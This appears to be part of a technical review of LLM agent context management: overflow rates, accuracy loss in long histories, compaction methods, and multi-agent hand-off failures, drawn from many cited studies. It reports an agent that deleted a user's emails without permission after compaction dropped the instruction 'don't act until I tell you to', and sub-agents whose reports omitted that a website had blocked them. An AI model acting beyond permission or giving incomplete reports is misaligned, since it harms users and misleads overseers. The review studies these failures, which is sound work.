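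### How often agents overflow

The most detailed counts come from Deng, Da and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-Bench Pro*, a collection of long programming tasks from real software projects. They ran models in SWE-agent, the scaffold from the Django study, and examined the failures. In the current version of their analysis, each run was limited to 50 turns and $2. Claude Sonnet 4 failed 533 times, and in 298 of those runs it never submitted a solution. They attribute 171 of those 298 missing submissions to long context, compared with only 10 of 394 for GPT-5.

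Long context therefore explains 57 per cent of Sonnet 4's unsubmitted runs, or 32 per cent of all its failures. The paper's text gives yet another figure, 35.6 per cent. That matches the table in an earlier version of the paper, where long context accounted for 249 of Sonnet 4's 699 failures. In that version, the general settings allowed up to 200 turns. The earlier table also covers more models:

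| Model (earlier version of the analysis) | Failed runs | Never submitted | Long context | Share of unsubmitted runs | Share of all failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 699 | 404 | 249 | 61.6% | 35.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 920 | 239 | 64 | 26.8% | 7.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | 915 | 424 | 64 | 15.1% | 7.0% |
| GPT-5 | 724 | 457 | 9 | 2.0% | 1.2% |
| Qwen3 32B | 792 | 406 | 5 | 1.2% | 0.6% |
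| GPT-4o | 789 | 220 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

These percentages are shares of failures, not the chance that an agent will overflow on a given task. Calculating that chance would require the total number of attempts behind each row, including successful ones. The public set's 731 tasks can't serve as that total, because four of the six rows have more failures than that. The table must therefore count some tasks more than once.

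A low count of context-window failures may not mean that a model manages its history well. An agent has to run for many turns before its history can gradually overflow the window, and one that fails early for another reason never gets that far. The analysis attributes all 220 of GPT-4o's unsubmitted runs to tool use. If those runs broke down after a few turns, they don't show how GPT-4o would have handled a full window.

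The caps on turns and cost presumably stopped some runs that would have overflowed later. With the prompt, window and reserve from the worked example, a 50-turn run overflows only if its turns add more than about 3,550 tokens on average, compared with about 875 for a 200-turn run. Sonnet 4 must therefore have taken in a lot of text per turn to overflow as often as it did under the tighter cap.

The labels are less exact than a count of error messages. Deng and colleagues had GPT-5 read the last 20 turns of each failed run and choose one category. They chose 20 turns because that agreed with human judgements better than 10 or 40 did. But a judge that reads only the end of a run would miss a huge file that the agent opened near the beginning. The earlier table also has only three labels for unsubmitted runs (tool use, long context and being stuck in a loop). None of them covers a run that hit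 the turn or cost limit, so the judge had to put such runs under another label.

The labels for loops and long context also overlap, because an agent that keeps reopening the same files in a loop also fills its window. In the earlier analysis, GPT-5 assigned 249 of Sonnet 4's unsubmitted runs to long context and another 119 to loops. Together these make up 91 per cent of all its unsubmitted runs. The combined figure is probably a better guide to Sonnet 4's weakness than the split between the two.

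None of these models is newer than 2025. Comparable counts for 2026 models are hard to find, and the best recent evidence is indirect. Smyth and colleagues gave agents collections of files to review, having checked that each collection would fit in the window of every proprietary model they tested. The collections ranged from 17,381 to 380,878 tokens. The largest would fill 76 per cent of Grok 4.6's window, and no other collection would fill more than 27 per cent of it. The largest would not have fitted in a 200,000-token window.

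Even so, the agents in that study, which also included four open-weight models, left at least one file unopened in 68 per cent of runs. Lack of space probably doesn't explain most of those gaps. A run can still overflow the window when the collection itself fits, because the agent also writes text and may open a file twice. But for tasks of this size, the window now seems to matter less than the agent's decisions about what to read.

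### Inputs too long for one pass

Direct inference has no growing history, but it can still overflow if the task is too long, that is, if P + R > W. A model with a 200,000-token window cannot answer a question about the 380,878-token collection in one pass, because the provider will reject the prompt. Here a scaffold can prevent an overflow instead of causing one, by letting the model read the material in pieces.

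An agent that opens one file after another will still fill its context window if the scaffold keeps every file in the history, though later than if all the files were in a single prompt. To handle more material than the window can hold, the scaffold has to keep most of it out of any one call. It can give each piece to a separate call and keep only the results, or it can remove each piece once the model has dealt with it.

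Zhang, Kraska and Khattab developed the first approach in *Recursive Language Models* (December 2025). Their scaffold stores the long input as a variable in a programming session, outside the model's window. The model receives the question and can write code to print part of the input, search it for a word or cut it into sections. It can also call a language model on any section and save the answer in another variable. The method is called recursive because a model handles its input partly by calling a model on smaller inputs. They used it to process inputs up to about a hundred times longer than the model's window.

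Reading in pieces also avoids the quadratic growth of an ordinary run. For example, a scaffold could divide an input of ten million tokens, ten times what the largest windows hold, into 100 sections of 100,000 tokens, and the model would read each section once. If each call returned a 500-token summary, the final call would have only 50,000 tokens of summaries to combine.

Zheng and colleagues tested splitting on a smaller scale. They tried to improve agents by adding records of earlier successful runs to the prompt. On questions about a knowledge graph, a database of linked facts, 16 such records raised the average input for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 2,978 tokens to 56,409. Several configurations with 16 or more records ran out of memory on 80-gigabyte graphics cards. The researchers then gave the model one record at a time and took a vote among the 16 results. The average input fell to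 11,002 tokens, and accuracy rose from 32 to 34 per cent. On database tasks, the same change cut the input from 17,874 tokens to 2,888 and raised accuracy from 61 to 75 per cent.

Each call has a shorter input than the single long prompt, but the total input appears to be longer. Inputs with a single record average 9,390 tokens on the knowledge-graph questions, so the figure of 11,002 appears to describe one of the 16 calls. All 16 would then total about 176,000 input tokens, roughly three times as many as the single long prompt.

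Splitting works well when the model can treat each section separately and combine the results, as when it looks for one sentence in a hundred sections or counts how often a name appears. Finding contradictions between sections is harder, because neither half of a contradiction looks wrong on its own. Checking every pair among 100 sections would take 4,950 calls. The model could instead compare short summaries, but these may leave out the details that conflict.

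## Errors in long contexts and the costs of shortening them

Models tend to become less accurate as their input grows, even when it fits easily in the context window. Engineers call this context rot. Shortening the history reduces the clutter, but it can also remove information the agent still needs.

### How accuracy falls as the history grows

Comparing short runs with long ones doesn't isolate the effect of length, because harder tasks take more turns. In *The Limits of Long-Context Reasoning in Automated Bug Fixing*, Raju, Ji and colleagues (2026) studied runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs from open-source projects, and found that failed runs used more tokens than successful ones. They couldn't tell whether the extra text caused the failures or the bugs were harder.

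Models were also given a single 64,000-token prompt that included every file the fix required. GPT-5-nano fixed none of the 100 bugs this way, though it had fixed 31 as an agent, with histories that mostly stayed under 30,000 tokens. Length probably explains only part of that gap. Many of the one-pass answers had wrong line numbers or named files that didn't exist, and an agent can catch such mistakes by opening the files and running tests.

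Zeng, Huang and He (2026), in *LOCA-bench*, kept the instructions the same and varied the amount of data around them. In one task, the agent has to collect the dates of final exams from a course website and an email inbox and enter them in a spreadsheet. A program generates the courses, announcements and emails, so the same instruction can apply to a few courses or many. The researchers measured the size of each version by running scripts that fetched everything an agent would need to read, then counting the tokens. They used 15 tasks, each in five random versions at seven sizes. A run passed only if the final state of the files and databases was entirely correct.

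| Model | 8,000 tokens of data | 32,000 | 64,000 | 128,000 | 256,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 72.0% | 60.0% | 52.0% | 38.7% | 21.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 64.0% | 40.0% | 36.0% | 21.3% | 17.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 96.0% | 84.0% | 65.3% | 34.0% | 14.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 78.7% | 61.3% | 45.3% | 10.7% | 6.7% |

The results for GPT-5.2 and Gemini are the easiest to interpret because their runs were, on average, far shorter than their context windows. With 128,000 tokens of data, GPT-5.2's runs averaged 141,000 tokens in a window of 400,000, and Gemini's averaged 101,000 in a window of 1.05 million. Claude and DeepSeek had windows of 200,000 and 130,000 tokens, and the scaffold cut off the oldest text when a history exceeded the window. Their scores therefore combine errors in long contexts with the effects of missing text. All four models date from late 2025, and newer ones may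 do better.

More data also means more records to process, and a single mistake fails the run. Suppose GPT-5.2 had an independent 72 per cent chance of handling each block of 8,000 tokens without a mistake. It would then pass only 0.5 per cent of the runs with 128,000 tokens, but it actually passed 38.7 per cent. This calculation is crude, because some of the added data is irrelevant and the tasks differ in difficulty. Even so, the falling scores alone don't prove that the model handled each record less reliably.

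The traces give more direct evidence. Zeng and colleagues describe four kinds of failure that they rarely saw in short runs, though they don't count the failures. The first is weaker reasoning. In the exam task, an agent ignored the exams announced by email and never looked up which course each exam belonged to. Agents also missed instructions. One had to add results to a file without changing its column names, but it made up its own names without ever opening the file.

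Another agent stopped exploring too early. It had to find certain products in a shop's catalogue, but it fetched only the first 100 of more than 200 and concluded that none matched. For most models, the number of tool calls levelled off at about 96,000 tokens of data even as the data kept growing, which suggests that stopping early was common. In the fourth kind of failure, the agent retrieves a figure correctly but later changes it. One agent read a machine's vibration as 1.61 and later recorded it as 2.46.

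### Simple operations in a crowded run

Researchers can test whether the surrounding text causes such errors by giving the model the failed operation by itself. Song, Su and colleagues (2025) did this in *Aegis*, as part of a study that looked for the first wrong step in each of 142 failed runs across five kinds of work. Often the agent had retrieved the right data and then made an elementary mistake, such as miscalculating an average or picking the wrong item as the most expensive. When the model received only the information it needed for the operation, it consistently got it right. In isolation, it could also apply an airline's rules about changing bookings, though it broke them during full runs.

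The table shows how often GPT-4.1 mishandled tool results in this way. The percentages in the paper's text don't match the counts in its table, so both appear here.

| Kind of work | Failed tasks out of 30 | Failures from mishandled tool results | Share from the counts | Share in the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline bookings | 12 | 5 | 42% | 25% |
| Retail orders | 11 | 5 | 45% | 67% |
| Customer-service records | 6 | 1 | 17% | 33% |
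| File management | 13 | 2 | 15% | not given |
| Medical records | 11 | 1 | 9% | not given |

Each run had a limit of 20,000 tokens, so these mistakes occurred in histories that would fill only a small part of a current context window. In the isolated test, the researchers not only removed the clutter but also chose which numbers mattered and what to do with them, choices the agent has to make for itself. The test therefore shows that the model can do the arithmetic, but it doesn't show that length alone caused the mistakes.

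Song and colleagues then changed the tools to do more of this work, for example by returning products already sorted by price. Mishandled results fell from five to two in the airline tasks and from five to one in retail. Some of these runs then failed later, and failures to follow the user's instructions rose from none to two in the airline tasks and from none to three in retail. In the medical tasks, a reminder that more records were available cut incomplete searches from ten to none, but four runs then hit a turn or token limit.

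An agent's own mistakes also stay in its history and can mislead it on later turns. Breunig (2026), in *The State of Context Engineering*, calls this context poisoning. His example is Gemini 2.5 Pro playing the original *Pokémon Red*. In that game the player has to give a thirsty guard lemonade, but in a 2004 remake the guard wants tea. The model kept searching for tea for "many, many hours". Deleting old text can remove such an error, but summarizing the text may preserve the error as a fact.

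### How a scaffold shortens the history

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, is a typical example of compaction. According to *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, it compacts the history when its estimated token count comes within 13,000 tokens of the usable window's limit, which leaves room for the summary. The scaffold replaces images with short markers, has the model write the summary, and starts a new history from it. It then reloads up to five files, totaling at most 50,000 tokens, so that the agent doesn't have to reopen the files it was working on.

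Other scaffolds start compacting earlier. Satish, Sinha and colleagues (2026) report in *Beyond Token Savings* that Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, compacts when the window is half full, and that OpenHands does so after 80 events by default.

In the example run from the previous section, the prompt takes 10,000 tokens and each turn adds 4,000. A scaffold that compacts the context when it reaches 180,000 tokens would do so after turn 43. If it kept the prompt and replaced the rest with a 5,000-token summary, turn 44 would start from 15,000 tokens instead of 182,000. Over 80 turns, the model would read about 7.4 million tokens, including the call that writes the summary, compared with 13.4 million in an unlimited window.

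Most coding sessions are never compacted, but those that are can use a large share of all tokens. *TraceLab* (2026) found at least one compaction in 9.7 per cent of sessions with Claude and Codex, and those sessions averaged 3.7 compactions each. Satish and colleagues cite a study of 13 million GitHub Copilot sessions in which the ones that needed compaction accounted for 44 per cent of all tokens.

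Besides summarising a history, a scaffold can shorten it by clearing old tool results, leaving the agent's requests and a short placeholder for each result. This needs no extra call to the model. A scaffold can also store material outside the history, in a file or database that the agent can open later. Many scaffolds combine these methods, and each can lose information in a different way.

| Method | A constraint | An error message | A record of finished work |
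|---|---|---|---|
| Clearing old tool results | Disappears if the agent read it in a file, such as a project's style rules | Disappears with the output of the failed test | The request remains, but not the result that showed whether it worked |
| Summarising | Disappears if the summary covers only the goal and the progress so far | May shrink to "tests failed", without the line number | May list a step as finished when the agent had only started it |
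| Storing material outside the history | Has no effect unless the agent opens the file | Remains available, but the agent may not look for it | The agent may repeat the work if it doesn't check |

Agents may rarely open stored material. In *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) saved every tool result they cleared from the context and gave the agent a tool to retrieve it. In 36 of the 64 settings with this tool, no agent used it. Providing the tool didn't improve accuracy over deleting the results, perhaps because an agent can usually reopen the file or rerun the command.

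Notes that the model writes for itself may be more useful. In *LOCA-bench* tests with 128,000 tokens of data, a tool for saving and reading such notes raised GPT-5.2's score from 38.7 to 44.0 per cent and Gemini's from 21.3 to 30.7 per cent, but DeepSeek's fell from 10.7 to 8.0 per cent.

### What summaries leave out

Compaction does the most harm when it loses instructions that exist only in the conversation. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to review an inbox and suggest emails to delete, and told it "don't act until I tell you to". The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of the 100 sessions. After compaction, a scripted message prompted the agent to continue but did not give it permission to delete anything, and the agent deleted emails in 30 sessions.

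The summary omitted the instruction in 75 of the 100 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 28 of those 75 (37 per cent), but in only 2 of the 25 (8 per cent) where the summary kept it. Repeating the instruction in the first message after compaction reduced sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. Some deletions may have remained because a summary can also change the goal. In one session, the summary described the task as deleting promotional emails and spam, although the user had asked only for suggestions.

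In a wider test, Wang and colleagues inserted constraints into histories of about 100,000 tokens, and only 17 per cent survived on average. Some of those histories were built by joining more than a hundred unrelated chats, which probably made the constraints harder to preserve. But the best method kept only 28.6 per cent of the constraints that occurred naturally in records of coding work. Shorter histories lost fewer constraints. On one set of agent records, about 90 per cent survived when the history was 10,000 tokens long.

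Newer models also lose instructions. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, tested models including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 on tasks where the agent must rebuild an existing program. The rules forbid copying the original, building a wrapper around it and going online. In their scaffold, the summary produced by compaction replaces the message that contains these rules. On average, the first summary omitted about one of the three rules, and by the tenth compaction about two were missing.

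The same study found that task scores hardly changed for these two models when the trigger moved between 160,000 and 380,000 tokens. Salle and colleagues attribute this to the tests' unchanging goals and to the agent's work staying on disk, which lets it recover most of what it forgets by reading its own files. The agent can't recover a missing rule that way, and losing one won't lower its score on a test that grades only the finished program. In real sessions between users and coding agents, compaction dropped instructions about how to work, or what to leave alone, about six times as often as descriptions of what to build.

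These scores come from few runs. One of the tests, which asks agents to reproduce the results of research papers, used three papers and ran each twice per setting. On this test, the older GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.38 with the lowest trigger and about 0.60 with triggers of 260,000 tokens or more, so frequent compaction may still harm some models.

Agents do worse when they lose information from their context, even if they can look it up again. Two studies used AppWorld, where agents operate simulated apps whose data remain available throughout the task. *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) found that success rates fell as the scaffold allowed less history, and that they fell more on longer tasks. *Adapting Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents with Counterfactual Continuations* (2026) found that agents took extra steps after compaction, often to reconstruct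 lost information. Most compactions did little damage, and a few caused most of the severe failures.

### How compaction changes success, cost and failures

Satish and colleagues compared 65 ways of shortening the history in nearly 35,000 runs. They used three open-weight models on 100 bugs from SWE-bench Verified and 40 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench. Every method kept the task's instructions word for word, so the agents could not lose the original rules, which happened in the study by Salle and colleagues. The table shows the percentage of SWE-bench attempts that succeeded.

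| Model | Full history | Clear tool results at a threshold | Clear tool results every turn | Summarise everything at a threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 53.0 | 53.7 | 51.3 | 42.0 |
| Devstral-Small-2-24B | 55.7 | 53.0 | 38.7 | 52.7 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 41.0 | 38.7 | 41.3 | 28.3 |

With Qwen, clearing tool results at a threshold used a little under 60 per cent of the original tokens, as did summarising, but only summarising lowered accuracy, by 11 points. Clearing after every turn hardly affected accuracy for Qwen or GLM but lowered it by 17 points for Devstral, so a method that works with one model may not work with another.

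Cost falls by a smaller proportion than token use. Clearing results at a threshold cut Qwen's token use by 43 per cent but its estimated input cost by only 29 per cent. The main reason is caching. When the scaffold changes something early in the history, the provider has to process everything after it again at full price.

Compaction worked less well on Terminal-Bench. Most methods cut Qwen's token use to between a quarter and two fifths of the original, but all of them made runs slower, and 11 of the 12 lowered the success rate by 5 to 13 percentage points. Writing the summaries took 28 to 46 per cent of the time in successful runs. Satish and colleagues suspect that coding agents can recover what they need from the code, while command-line tasks depend more on earlier results.

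Shortening an agent's history can also cause it to hit other limits. On SWE-bench, GLM often ran out of time when the scaffold used summaries, and Devstral often ran out of steps when the scaffold cleared results every turn. Time limits also stopped many of the unsuccessful Terminal-Bench runs. But Satish and colleagues don't count overflows, and they started compaction at 24,000 tokens or less, well below the models' context windows. Their study therefore can't show how many runs avoided an overflow but then hit another limit.

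Fan and colleagues counted overflows. They tested four models on all 500 SWE-bench Verified bugs and 89 Terminal-Bench tasks, with windows from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens. They compared no compaction with four methods: clearing results, clearing with a retrieval tool, summarising, and a combination of all three. No run overflowed under any of the four methods.

| Average over the four models | 32,000-token window | 128,000-token window |
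|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench: runs that overflowed without compaction | 78.7% | 8.7% |
| SWE-bench: gain in success from compaction | 35.7 points | 2.7 points |
| Terminal-Bench: runs that overflowed without compaction | 61.0% | 12.1% |
| Terminal-Bench: gain in success from compaction | 9.5 points | 2.8 points |

On SWE-bench with the smallest window, compaction prevented an overflow in 79 of every 100 runs but produced only 36 more successes. In most of the runs where it prevented an overflow, the agent worked longer and still failed. On Terminal-Bench, only about one in six such runs succeeded.

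Fan and colleagues also had GPT-5.5 label the first stage that went wrong in each unsolved SWE-bench run with the largest window. With Nemotron-3 550B, the largest model, between 58 and 65 per cent of these runs failed while writing the fix, whatever the compaction method. The smallest model, Nemotron-3 30B, most often failed to find the right file, in 50 to 56 per cent of unsolved runs. It is unsurprising that these shares varied little between compaction methods, because few runs overflowed a window this large. With a 32,000-token window and no compaction, by contrast, most runs ended while the agent was still searching for the relevant code.

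### When compaction pays

Whether compaction raises success depends mainly on how many runs would otherwise overflow. Let *r* be that share of runs, *s* the share of them that compaction turns into successes, and *h* the share of all other runs that it turns from success into failure. Then

change in success = rs − (1 − r)h

With the 128,000-token window, 8.7 per cent of SWE-bench runs overflowed, and compaction raised the success rate by 2.7 percentage points. If compaction did not harm the other runs, it must have turned about 31 per cent of the overflowing runs from failures into successes. The gain would have disappeared if compaction had also caused just 3 per cent of the other runs to fail.

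Triggering compaction late keeps that harm small, because runs that fit in the window are never compacted. Satish and colleagues found the same advantage at much shorter lengths. When they raised Qwen's trigger from 10,000 to 20,000 tokens on a smaller set of 25 bugs, average compactions per attempt fell from 4.9 to 1.2. Success with full summaries rose from 50.7 to 62.7 per cent, and cost and running time fell.

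An early trigger can still make sense for saving money, especially if the scaffold clears only bulky tool results that the agent can fetch again. The scaffold can then summarise the history only if it is still too long. Fan and colleagues tested a combined method that works this way, clearing results at 60 per cent of the usable window and summarising at 85 per cent. It cost the least of the four compaction methods in seven of eight comparisons, with similar success.

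Compaction helps much less with errors that occur while the history still fits. In *LOCA-bench*, summarising lowered GPT-5.2's score on 128,000 tokens of data from 38.7 to 36.0 per cent, a difference of two runs out of 75. Summarising started at 200,000 tokens, but runs without compaction averaged 141,000, so many runs probably never reached that point. Letting the model write code that called the tools and returned only the final result worked better. It raised GPT-5.2's score to 49.3 per cent and DeepSeek's from 10.7 to 24.0 per cent, and shortened the runs. This method keeps most of the raw data out of the history, so there is less to summarise or delete later.

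The most dependable way to preserve essential instructions is to handle them separately from the summary. Wang and colleagues built a step that finds the user's constraints and adds them to the shortened history after compaction. Over 90 per cent of the constraints then survived in all three kinds of conversation they tested, without any change to the model or how it wrote summaries.

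## Failed hand-offs between agents

Giving parts of a task to sub-agents keeps each agent's history short, but the final answer depends on what the agents pass to one another. A hand-off has five steps, and each tends to fail in a different way. The orchestrator decides to delegate, writes the sub-task, lets the sub-agent work, receives a report, and uses that report in its answer.

| Step | Failure | Example from the growth-rate task |
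|---|---|---|
| Decide to delegate | No delegation | The orchestrator gives Kenya's growth from memory when it should have asked for a search |
| Write the sub-task | Distorted request | The request asks for nominal growth instead of real growth |
| Let the sub-agent work | Stalled sub-agent | The sub-agent repeats one search until its allowance runs out |
| Return a report | Unreported error | The report doesn't mention that a website refused the visit |
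| Use the report | Correct answer rejected or requested again | The orchestrator has the right figure but sends out the same request a second time |

### Delegation before and after the training cutoff

Stojanovska and colleagues tested delegation on tasks that seem ideal for it, because every question has independent parts. The questions cover growth rates, the release years of five books, the ages of Nobel laureates when they won, and the launch years of four award-winning products.

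Each dataset has older facts, from 2014 to 2021, and newer ones, from 2025 and 2026. The training data for all four models in the study (Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-30B) ends after the older facts and before the newer ones became available.

Every model answered the questions in four set-ups. With no tools, it answered from memory. As a single agent, it searched the web itself. Under forced delegation, it was told to pass every part of the question to a sub-agent, and under optional delegation, it could answer a part directly if it knew the answer. In both delegation set-ups, the orchestrator and its sub-agents were copies of the same model. The table shows the average share of items answered correctly in each set-up.

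| Set-up | Older facts | Newer facts |
|---|---|---|
| No tools | 0.53 | 0.01 |
| Single agent | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Forced delegation | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Optional delegation | 0.74 | 0.64 |

Delegation made little difference on older facts. On newer facts, the single agent did almost as well as on older ones, while forced and optional delegation each dropped by about ten percentage points. Across the 32 combinations of model, dataset and period, forced delegation did worse than the single agent in 21 and better in 10, and optional delegation did worse in 22 and better in 7.

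The models differed a great deal, as the results for newer facts in three of the datasets show.

| Model | Books: single agent | Books: forced delegation | Growth: single agent | Growth: forced delegation | Nobel: single agent | Nobel: forced delegation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| GPT-5 | 0.91 | 0.60 | 0.89 | 0.35 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
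| gpt-oss-120b | 0.85 | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.28 | 0.39 |

GPT-5 accounts for more than half of the average loss under forced delegation. Its drop on growth rates is far too large to be chance, but some of the smaller differences could be, because there are only 12 newer Nobel questions and 20 newer book questions.

The search limits may also have put the teams at a disadvantage. On a growth-rate question, a single agent could use five of its eight searches on Kenya, while each sub-agent had only two searches and three page openings. The orchestrator could call up to eight sub-agents, so the team's total allowance was larger, but every new attempt at a difficult country began with an empty history.

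### What went wrong at each step

Under optional delegation, orchestrators answered 21 per cent of items from memory. This saves a search when the memory is right, but gpt-oss-120b dated the novel *The Room on Rue Amélie* to 2021 without searching. Under forced delegation, the same model found the correct year, 2018. Such decisions explain only a small part of the overall loss, because optional delegation scored only two or three points below forced delegation.

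Distorted requests did more damage. The book questions list titles without saying they are books, and orchestrators often added a guess at the type of work. Under forced delegation, GPT-5 added a guess to up to 98 per cent of its requests about older books, and 93 per cent of these guesses were right. For newer books, only 6 per cent were right, apparently because GPT-5 mistook the book for a more familiar work of the same name.

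One question gave a list of books that included *The Night We Met*, a 2026 novel by Abby Jimenez. GPT-5 instead asked its sub-agent for the release year of Lord Huron's song of the same name. The sub-agent correctly replied 2015, which was the wrong answer for the user. It might have questioned the request if it had seen the rest of the list, but it received only this title.

A sub-agent may follow a distorted request even when its search results contradict it. For *The Calamity Club*, another 2026 novel, GPT-5 as orchestrator sent its sub-agent a request for the most notable film or short film of that title. The 2026 book appeared three times in the search results, but the sub-agent still guessed 1913, and GPT-5 used that year in its answer.

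Single agents also add wrong details to their searches. In gpt-oss-120b's own searches for newer books, 28 per cent of the kinds of work it added were right, not much better than the 21 per cent in its delegated requests. But a single agent has the user's question, its own guess and the search results in one history, so it has a better chance of noticing the mistake.

Some sub-agents stalled because they repeated their first search, which used up both of the searches they had. In one search for growth figures, gpt-oss-120b followed "Turkey real GDP growth 2025" with "2025 real GDP growth Turkey". About 7 per cent of follow-up searches by single agents repeated the previous search in this way, compared with 11 per cent under delegation. Most of the difference came from GPT-5, whose rate rose from 8 to 19 per cent.

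Websites blocked 13 per cent of page visits by single agents, 17 per cent under forced delegation and 20 per cent under optional delegation. The table shows how often each set-up still got the item right after a failed visit.

| Set-up | After a website refused the visit | After a page had no readable content |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 73% | 60% |
| Forced delegation | 54% | 50% |
| Optional delegation | 52% | 45% |

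An orchestrator may never learn that its sub-agent was blocked. In one run, the orchestrator told its sub-agent to get a growth rate from the World Bank's website, which blocked the visit. The sub-agent's report didn't mention this, so the orchestrator kept sending requests that the site also blocked. The gap between 73 and 54 per cent may overstate the effect of missing reports, since the blocked items differed between set-ups and some may have been harder.

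Orchestrators challenged only 0.2 to 0.3 per cent of correct sub-agent reports. In one trace, a sub-agent correctly reported that *A Gathering of Shadows* came out in 2016, but the orchestrator recalled 2022 and wrote "Subagent is wrong." Orchestrators much more often requested the same item again, which they did after 6.4 per cent of correct reports about older facts and 8.8 per cent of those about newer ones.

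These repeated requests seem to waste calls more than they cause wrong answers. GPT-5 re-sent as many as 54 per cent of its sub-tasks on questions about older growth rates, yet it still answered at least 97 per cent of those questions correctly. Distorted requests and unreported errors therefore probably reduced accuracy more than anything orchestrators did with correct reports.

### What better instructions can fix

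Stojanovska and colleagues found that telling agents not to repeat equivalent searches had almost no effect. Qwen's share of repeated searches on the book questions fell from 19.4 to 17.7 per cent, and GPT-5's rose from 4.4 to 6.6 per cent.

They also told sub-agents to report the address of any page they couldn't open. On newer growth rates, this raised GPT-5's accuracy from 0.43 to 0.51 under optional delegation and from 0.35 to 0.44 under forced delegation, closing only about a sixth of the gap to the single agent's 0.89 in each case. With gpt-oss-120b, accuracy fell by eight or nine points. Each result comes from 30 questions, so the size of these changes is uncertain, but better error reports don't solve the whole problem.

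Stricter rules would create new problems. A ban on added details would have prevented the confusion between the novel and the song, but such details can also help, as when an orchestrator named Kristen Ashley as the author of *Sebring* and the sub-agent found the right book. A rule to accept every report would stop orchestrators from rejecting correct answers but would also make them accept wrong ones.

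Another option is to send the user's original question along with each sub-task. The sub-agent could then compare the two and notice that it was asked for a song when the question was about a list of novels. This would add only a few dozen tokens to each request. It might help less when a request is accurate but leaves out details that the original question doesn't supply either.

Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *AgentAsk*, trained a small model to read every message between agents and, if something looked wrong, ask one of them a short question before the work continued. This checker first learned from examples written by a stronger model. Further training rewarded questions that settled the problem and penalised those that needed a follow-up. Across five sets of test questions, the checker raised accuracy by up to 4.69 per cent and added less than 10 per cent to cost and running time.

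### Whether the five steps cover other systems

Before building their checker, Lin and colleagues found errors that can be used to test the five steps. Their annotators labelled the messages in 824 logs of multi-agent runs and sorted the errors into four types.

| Error type | Share of errors | What goes wrong | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal corruption | 36.8% | An agent passes on a wrong fact, a wrong unit or broken data | The sub-agent's work or its report |
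| Data gap | 29.1% | A message leaves out a condition, a unit or a special case | The request or the report |
| Referential drift | 27.3% | Two agents use one name for different things | Usually the request |
| Capability gap | 6.8% | A task goes to an agent that isn't suited to it | The decision to delegate |

Most of these errors fit the five steps, but the list of failures needs two additions. The more important one is that an orchestrator may accept a wrong report. The table at the start of the section includes only the opposite mistake, yet signal corruption was the most common error in these logs. It spreads because the next agent uses the wrong information without checking it, which is how the year 1913 for *The Calamity Club* reached the user.

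An orchestrator may also delegate to the wrong agent, or to one that doesn't exist. Żywot, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?*, describe an orchestrator that needed information from a video and requested a video-analysis tool the system didn't have. It repeated the request until it reached its turn limit. When the same model wrote out its reasoning before acting, it detected that the tool was missing and used another one.

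The four error types also leave out some of the five steps, because Lin and colleagues labelled messages. An orchestrator that wrongly answers from memory sends no message, and a sub-agent that repeats a search may still send a clear report. The percentages therefore exclude delegation failures that produce no faulty message.

The five steps fit much less well when agents debate as equals. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), Pitre, Hou and colleagues examined 3,211 failed debates about medicine, finance, programming and other subjects. In most of them, several agents answered the same question separately, then read each other's answers and could change their own, for up to five rounds. Because every agent had the whole question, no agent had to write a sub-task or report on one.

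The most common problems were failures to correct a mistake, in 94.9 per cent of the failed debates, and failures in how the group reached agreement, in 83.4 per cent. Only the last of the five steps closely matches a failure here, because an agent can receive a correct answer and not use it. In 13.5 per cent of all debates, an agent in the minority began with the correct answer but the group settled on a wrong one. Correct minorities persuaded the group in only 5.8 per cent. Agreeing too early is a failure of group decisions and matches none of the five steps.

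Finding an error in the trace of a failed run also doesn't prove that the error caused the failure. Pitre and colleagues found at least one error in 91.2 per cent of a sample of 500 successful debates. Mistakes in reasoning were equally common in successful and failed debates, at 35 per cent. But the agents kept to a wrong understanding of the question in 60 per cent of failed debates and only 8 per cent of successful ones. The labelling may explain part of that gap, because the model that labelled the failed debates was told they had failed, while the one that labelled the successful debates wasn't told the outcome.

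### The case for delegation

Besides keeping histories short, delegation can save time. If the orchestrator in the growth-rate task sends out all four requests at once, the sub-agents can work simultaneously. If each sub-agent makes three calls, the user waits for five calls in a row, compared with nine for a single agent. The five are one call to send the requests, three by the sub-agents and one to write the answer. But the provider does more work, because the team makes 14 calls in total.

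Delegation can also improve accuracy. Qwen did better under forced delegation than as a single agent in six of the eight combinations of dataset and period, with a gain of 25 points on newer products. Stojanovska and colleagues don't establish why. As a single agent, Qwen made fewer searches than the other models and opened few pages, so giving each item its own sub-agent may have led to searches it would otherwise have skipped.

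A team can also do better than a single agent for reasons unrelated to hand-offs. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, discuss an earlier criticism that most comparisons give the team more information, tools or text to work with. They varied how the agents worked together on 100 forecasting questions while keeping the model and its information the same. No difference between two arrangements remained statistically significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons, though they could have missed moderate differences with so few questions.

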